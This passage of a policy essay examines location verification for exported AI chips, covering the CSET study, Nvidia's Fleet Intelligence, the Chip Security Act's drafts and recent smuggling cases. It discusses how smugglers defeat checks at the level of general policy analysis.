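The check times a signal's journey to the chip's key, which may not be in the same place as the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. The thief could then put the key on an ordinary computer in Johor, whose prompt replies would make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a "fingerprint" of its hardware instead, and their method recognised chips with up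 to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. An attacker who takes over a landmark server can record a false time without the key.

Disconnecting thousands of chips so that they don't reply is easy, whereas stealing thousands of keys is probably a lot of work. Some legally held chips won't reply either, because they are in a shipping crate or warehouse without a connection, or in a secure data centre that is deliberately kept off the internet. CAIS Action Fund points to on-site audits as an alternative for those data centres. A missing reply is therefore informative only if somebody has a record of which chips should be replying, and from where.

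When there is a record of who holds each chip, a chip that stops replying can be quite informative. If the smugglers who fooled Nvidia's inspectors in Malaysia had been required to connect their 2,400 H100s for regular checks, all the chips would have stopped replying at about the same time. Investigators would then have known whom to ask, though not where the chips had gone.

Location checks wouldn't work on most chips that are already in China. Older chips would need new firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself, and a smuggler has no reason to install it.

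A location check also cannot detect remote access, because renting out a chip does not move it. Grunewald writes that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Any of those servers that stayed in its registered data centre would pass every location check, even while engineers in China used it. Detecting that use requires checking the cloud company's customers.

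### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a more sceptical study, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen. It judged location checks on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, an outsider should be able to confirm the result, the result should be precise enough to use, the check should resist cheating, and the checker should be able to run it repeatedly.

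Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview CSET published the following month. The study covered physical, mail-in, and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

Avellar and Grunewald rate a version of mail-in inspections as highly effective, though not everyone agrees. BIS would pick chips at random from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest US embassy or consulate. That would be hard if chips registered in Malaysia were actually in Shenzhen. They don't expect this to disrupt data centres much, since one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators already replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. A smuggler could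 defeat the check by putting the requested chip's serial number on a different chip. Embassy staff could catch that by powering up the chip and checking its key, but this would be a new job for an embassy.

Physical inspections can fail too. US prosecutors allege that the men charged in the Supermicro case put serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China, and that one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. A replica cannot sign a random number, so an inspector who also ran an attestation check would have noticed that the servers were fake.

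CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of inspections and pings. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET therefore recommends pings as the main method, with inspectors following up on the leads. This seems right because BIS has few inspectors and pings become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows.

CSET is more cautious about the system's benefits. It expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that the amount of smuggling they would deter is "unknowable". CSET also thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. One is accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre travels 20 miles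 and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even that accuracy requires a nearby server and very little stray delay. A check accurate to 20 miles can generally tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it could miss a vetted company in Johor passing its chips to an unvetted one nearby.

### Who should run the system and who should report

CSET would initially let companies choose any method that meets its criteria. After a testing period, BIS could require one method or continue to let companies choose.

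A chip may change hands several times, and each new owner might assume that someone else is keeping track of it. CSET would therefore make a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, checking that it is there, and reporting when it is not. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, but CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would instead have chip manufacturers set up the servers, and have exporters or end users start the checks when BIS asks.

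CSET has the better argument on this point. If Nvidia ran the servers, its staff would have to decide whether a 30-millisecond reply from a customer's chip was due to network congestion or smuggling. Every suspicious result in Nvidia's files could also become evidence of what it knew. An independent operator would have much less reason to ignore suspicious results. Nvidia writes the firmware, so the law would still have to require it to cooperate.

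### Cost and scale

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware alone would cost under $1 million, and the landmark servers another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They credit both figures to the 2024 IAPS paper, although its summary gives only the lower total. That total may be for a small network that only has to rule out China as a chip's location. The higher range is the safer estimate for a permanent system, and it better fits CSET's description of the cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

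Even $12.5 million a year is only about a tenth of what the Chinese buyer paid for the 2,400 H100s. Following up the results may cost more. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed a check, someone would have to explain 1,000 failures, which is about two-thirds of the number of end-use checks BIS made for all goods in 2023. Chips are installed in large groups, so those failures might come from only a handful of sites, but a system with many false alarms would still overwhelm the agency.

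*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press in May 2025, argued that tracking chips in real time was "simply not feasible at scale" because they sit inside devices and servers, often within opaque or many-layered infrastructure. It added that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers in the region or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties.

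The first half of this argument is out of date. Researchers have run a basic version of the timing check on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and Nvidia has since built its own version. An anti-smuggling check doesn't need to follow chips in real time, because a reply once a day or once a week would show that a chip had not gone to China. The point about context still holds, but it is an argument that a location duty cannot replace a duty to know the customer.

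### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia introduced its version, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It uses server operating data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The delays are in communication with servers that Nvidia runs, and the chips confirm their identity by attestation, so the basic method is the one IAPS proposed.

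Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025 is more than four times as large. Customers could also choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence until Nvidia announced in November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to, and smugglers would have been very unlikely to opt in.

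Another problem is that attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times. That leaves out older chips such as the H100. Researchers had already tried the timing method on the H100, so the gap may have more to do with Nvidia's software than with the chip.

The main difference between Fleet Intelligence and CSET's proposal is who controls the information. Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence's servers, whereas CSET wants an independent operator. During an audit, customers use the results to show BIS that their chips are where they should be, and Nvidia has not said whether BIS will see the data at other times. CSET wants one body to keep a record of every chip's intended location and report any missing chips. Fleet Intelligence could supply much of the evidence for such reports, but it does not create a duty to make them.

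### From export checks to wider agreements

Some researchers are interested in location checks for reasons beyond smuggling. Training the most advanced AI models takes very large numbers of chips, often in one place, so a government that knew where the chips were would have some idea of who could train such a model. IAPS suggested using location data to find large clusters and roughly estimate the size of model each could train. It pointed to a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required reports on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. It also raised the possibility of chips that slow down or stop working if they cannot confirm their location. Nvidia's warnings about kill switches are about this use.

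Avellar and Grunewald also consider future international agreements on AI safety. Governments that agreed to limit or report large training runs would want to check each other's compliance. Export controls offer a chance to test the methods on a narrower problem, and that work would be useful even if no agreement followed.

Verifying an agreement would be much harder than checking the location of exported chips. IAPS thought that finding clusters would be impractical if a location could be wrong by more than several kilometres, and CSET's best case is an error of about 32 kilometres. An agreement would also have to cover chips that were never exported, and chips from Huawei and other companies, which Nvidia's software does not support.

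It would also have to establish who was using the chips and for what. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective and fairly intrusive. Such an audit could show that a customer had rented 20,000 chips for three months, which would be grounds for asking questions, but it wouldn't show whether the customer had trained a new model or run an existing one for millions of users.

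Location checks are hardest when the party being inspected is a government. IAPS distinguished companies that fear being caught from states that are willing to spend heavily and don't mind being caught, and thought that only provably secure hardware or software would work against such states. A government can seize landmark servers on its territory, control the fibre that connects them, and put its best engineers to work on extracting keys. It could also leave a data centre undeclared. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on inspecting individual facilities in the 1980s contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities instead of only the sites on its list.

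## How the rules and Nvidia's position changed in 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration opened a legal route for selling some controlled Nvidia chips to China. Until then BIS had presumed it would refuse a licence. A new rule let it consider applications case by case for the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and for chips of similar or lower performance. An exporter had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The buyer also needed know-your-customer procedures good enough to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

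The rule required exporters to check the buyer only if they wanted one of these licences. An exporter selling the same chip to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent generally needed no licence, and could still take the customer's word if it saw no red flag. The stricter checks therefore applied to openly Chinese buyers, but smugglers usually pretend to be from somewhere else.

### The Supermicro indictment

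In March, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They did not charge the company. According to the indictment, a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and acted as a front for Chinese customers. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* says the men allegedly set up dummy servers to fool inspectors, using hair dryers to remove and attach labels.

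If the allegations are true, Nvidia would have learned very little by vetting its own customer. Supermicro is a large American company that Nvidia has supplied for years, and the alleged deception took place at the next sale, with help from a senior insider. A chip designer can't see every resale, but these orders were large enough for Nvidia to ask where the servers would be housed. At roughly $300,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion buys more than 8,000 servers, which would need something like 80 megawatts of power. BIS had told sellers in May 2025 to look harder at sites above 10 megawatts.

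The prosecution relied on existing law and did not change the seller's duties. A second case that month didn't change them either. In that case, the Justice Department accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send restricted Nvidia hardware to China. The Washington Examiner describes the hardware as 600 chips worth $170 million, but that is about $283,000 each, so the 600 are probably servers.

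### The Chip Security Act

The Supermicro case made the Chip Security Act, which had been in committee since May 2025, more urgent. Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House with seven cosponsors, including Republicans John Moolenaar and Darin LaHood and Democrat Bill Foster, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version.

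FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), a supporter's summary, describes the bill as a requirement on "advanced chip manufacturers". The original text, the House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every controlled chip before it was exported or transferred abroad, and left the department to decide which company had to do what.

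Within the same 180 days, Commerce also had to create a reporting duty. Anyone with an export licence "or other authorization" would have to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Export law most clearly lacked this duty, but the draft defined the wrong place and the wrong user by comparison with the application for the licence or authorisation. A server maker that needed no licence to ship to Malaysia would have filed no application, so it could argue that it had nothing to report. Nvidia could have argued this even more strongly, because it sold to that server maker inside the United States.

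Huizenga's drafts soon became more flexible about methods. One from July 2025, on the House Rules Committee's website, counted on-site audits and certificates from American companies as security mechanisms. In August he drafted the Act as an amendment to that year's defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but it did not become law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill on 26 March 2026 in a 42–0 roll call vote, according to the official action record reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office, gave the same count. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but it was published that afternoon, perhaps before the committee had taken the recorded vote.

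The approved bill doubled the deadlines for location checks and the reporting duty to a year, although it still obliged Commerce to write a reporting duty. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the delays and to the word "periodic" in the clause on audits. Rehman has no legal training, but the second objection is a good one. A periodic audit can be announced in advance, which gives smugglers time to prepare, as they did for Nvidia's inspectors in Malaysia. Commerce could require surprise visits when it writes the rule, but the bill doesn't oblige it to.

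Huizenga then offered another version, dated 28 June, as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, a yearly law that Congress almost always passes (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for checks | 180 days after enactment | One year, following a report to Congress at 210 days |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible form of location verification | Audits, attestations by trusted companies, ping-based checks, or others that Commerce approves |
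| Purpose of the check | To verify the chip's location | To verify that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Reporting diversion | Commerce must require it of authorised exporters | Commerce "may" require it |
| Stronger checks later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Penalties | No clause of its own | A breach counts as a violation of the main export-control statute |

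The biggest loss is in reporting. In March the final rule had to include a reporting requirement, but by June it only "may include" one, so a Commerce Department that did not want to burden chip companies could leave it out.

The June text is also narrower, focusing on chips that reach "destinations of concern", which are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. If a vetted company in Johor passed its chips to an unvetted one nearby, the 2025 bill would have treated that as diversion to another user, but the June check would not need to detect it.

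The amendment reaches further up the supply chain than the 2025 bill. That bill let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user, but only authorised exporters had to supply the information. The June text lets Commerce demand it from anyone involved in a chip's "design, manufacture, sale", security or distribution, which would include Nvidia even when its own sale was domestic. Under another clause, nothing in the text directs Commerce to apply the security requirements to a factory that doesn't design the chips. This protects TSMC and leaves Nvidia as an obvious candidate for those requirements. Commerce would still have to consult the public on which "categories of persons" must comply, so Congress would leave much of the central question to an agency.

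Under the penalty clause, a company that fails to carry out a duty under the Act, such as a required check or report, could face a civil fine without proof of intent. If the company did everything required, it would not be liable under this clause merely because a smuggler diverted a chip.

Several changes address objections that Nvidia and others raised in 2025. The amendment drops the proposed study of ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips. It also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The amendment doesn't ban kill switches, and Commerce may have other powers to require one, but the bill no longer suggests one.

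Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers were not enough to deal with foreign chips outside the scheme. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Because this test is fairly demanding, an administration that wants to protect chip exports would find it easier to choose light audits and write no reporting rule.

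### Industry's objections and the case that tracking works

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, opposes the Act. Rehman suspects its lobbying lengthened the deadlines. She offers no direct evidence, but Huizenga's office says the bill benefited from "industry feedback", and the June text repeatedly requires Commerce to consult companies and consider American technology leadership.

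Companies that develop tracking technology took the other side in a June letter. They know what their products can do, but they would also gain customers if the law required chip tracking, so their assurances warrant some skepticism.

Foster's account is more useful because it comes from a conversation with the company the bill would affect most. Nvidia privately told him that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November report in MIT Technology Review. This is one participant's version, but it is believable because Nvidia had already said much the same in public.

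The Senate has also passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report export violations. It could bring in information from employees when their managers are involved in the violations, as prosecutors allege was the case at Supermicro, but it would not require companies to report anything.

### Chinese subsidiaries and remote users

BIS issued guidance in May 2026 on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, whose treatment had been unclear a year earlier. To follow it, a seller has to find out who ultimately owns a buyer, which an address in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur doesn't show. Like the 2025 guidance, it created no new offence but made it harder for sellers to claim ignorance. This strengthened the duty to check the buyer and left the other duties unchanged.

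In November, the Commerce Department turned to remote access, with new rules on who may use advanced chips over the internet. Location checks cannot detect this kind of use. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December, chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

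A cloud company can check its renters much more easily than a chip designer can, because it opens their accounts and bills them, while Nvidia might never learn their names. Nvidia nevertheless said it was applying the new rules worldwide, and it backed efforts in Congress to give them explicit authority in law. That authority could matter in court. Export law developed around goods and technology that cross borders, and a company challenging the rules could argue that renting out time on a chip in Malaysia is not an export.

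### Megaspeed and what a seller knew

The Megaspeed affair tests how the existing knowledge standard applies to Nvidia itself. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, rented chips to Chinese companies, which was often legal. Nvidia's legal risk depends mainly on whether chips physically went to China and what its staff knew when they sold or serviced them.

In his written testimony for the December hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He also said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed was diverting or would divert" them. If true, these statements rule out deliberate help, but they don't fully answer the legal question, because wilfully avoiding the facts can also count as knowledge. Investigators would want to know which red flags Nvidia's staff saw,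 what questions they asked, and whether the answers made sense.

Nvidia's statement that it had located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips is some evidence in its favour. But a search after the sale shows less about what the company knew beforehand, and "substantially" leaves some chips unaccounted for. Huang told the senators that recent press reports had raised more questions and that Nvidia was still investigating. After those reports, Nvidia would find it much harder to say it had no warning if it sold Megaspeed more chips or serviced the existing ones without resolving the doubts.

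Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive is relevant only because what he knew can count as Nvidia's knowledge. The relationship alone does not show that she told him chips were going to China, but if she did, that could matter a great deal.

Some lawmakers have made a more serious allegation. Rep. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called her a "potential Chinese intelligence asset", and Rep. Don Bacon said that a Chinese spy had "compromised and exploited" Huang, according to VoteWiser's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*. Huang testified that he had not believed she was a spy, had never given her confidential information, and had not been warned about her by the government. Nvidia's board, which reinstated him as chief executive in November, said after consulting senior officials that his return posed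 no national security risk. Senator John Cornyn asked what the board had based that conclusion on. Even if the allegation proved true, it would not establish that Nvidia knew of any diversion, since an intelligence agent would have had good reason to hide it from Huang.

Nvidia's internal records could reveal more about what it knew than testimony can. Scott said at the hearing that he would demand Nvidia preserve all documents on the matter. A sales manager's email about where Megaspeed's servers were going, for example, would be better evidence than anything in the chief executive's private life.

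### Nvidia's new position

On 30 November, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement makes the "optional software features" that Nvidia defended in 2025 mandatory for these customers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Bloomberg reporters described the wider package as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

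The company also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after shipment. It created a chief compliance officer post that reports to both Huang and the board, and an intelligence team led by a vice president. The board had already set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

The announcement mainly affects one of the four duties, checking where a chip is after a sale, and it does so through Nvidia's terms of business. Nvidia can relax those terms if a large customer objects or political attention moves on. The terms also cover only cloud companies, so a smuggler could avoid them by posing as a manufacturer or a research institute that wants chips for its own use. Nvidia might eventually prefer a legal duty to a voluntary one, partly because a law could set the same terms for every exporter and keep Nvidia from losing sales to a less careful competitor.

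Huang's testimony was very different from his 2025 claim that there was no evidence of diversion. He told the committee he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that government and industry had to act together. He is right, but that is a poor reason to keep companies' part voluntary. Huang also said that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government. If so, a law requiring it to report credible signs of diversion should add fairly little to its burden.

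Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was not persuaded and accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify selling chips to China and of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. Scott asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

### The defence bill in December

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law in 2026 is the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by Senator Banks's office in July, said the Senate version would include the Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which covers chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, according to E&E News' *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*, and the two chambers then had to agree on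 a final text. American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter urging House leaders to keep all three measures in the bill.

On the day of Huang's testimony, Scott first signalled support for the chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. His support matters because his committee handles export controls in the Senate. Congress had not yet agreed on the final text or voted on it. If it adopts the June wording and the president signs the bill in December, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require location checks, and reporting will remain up to the department.

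Foster is already planning another bill, on licensing. In 2025 he said he wanted to prevent chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. If the new bill does that, Nvidia's warnings about kill switches will apply to it far more than they did to a location check.
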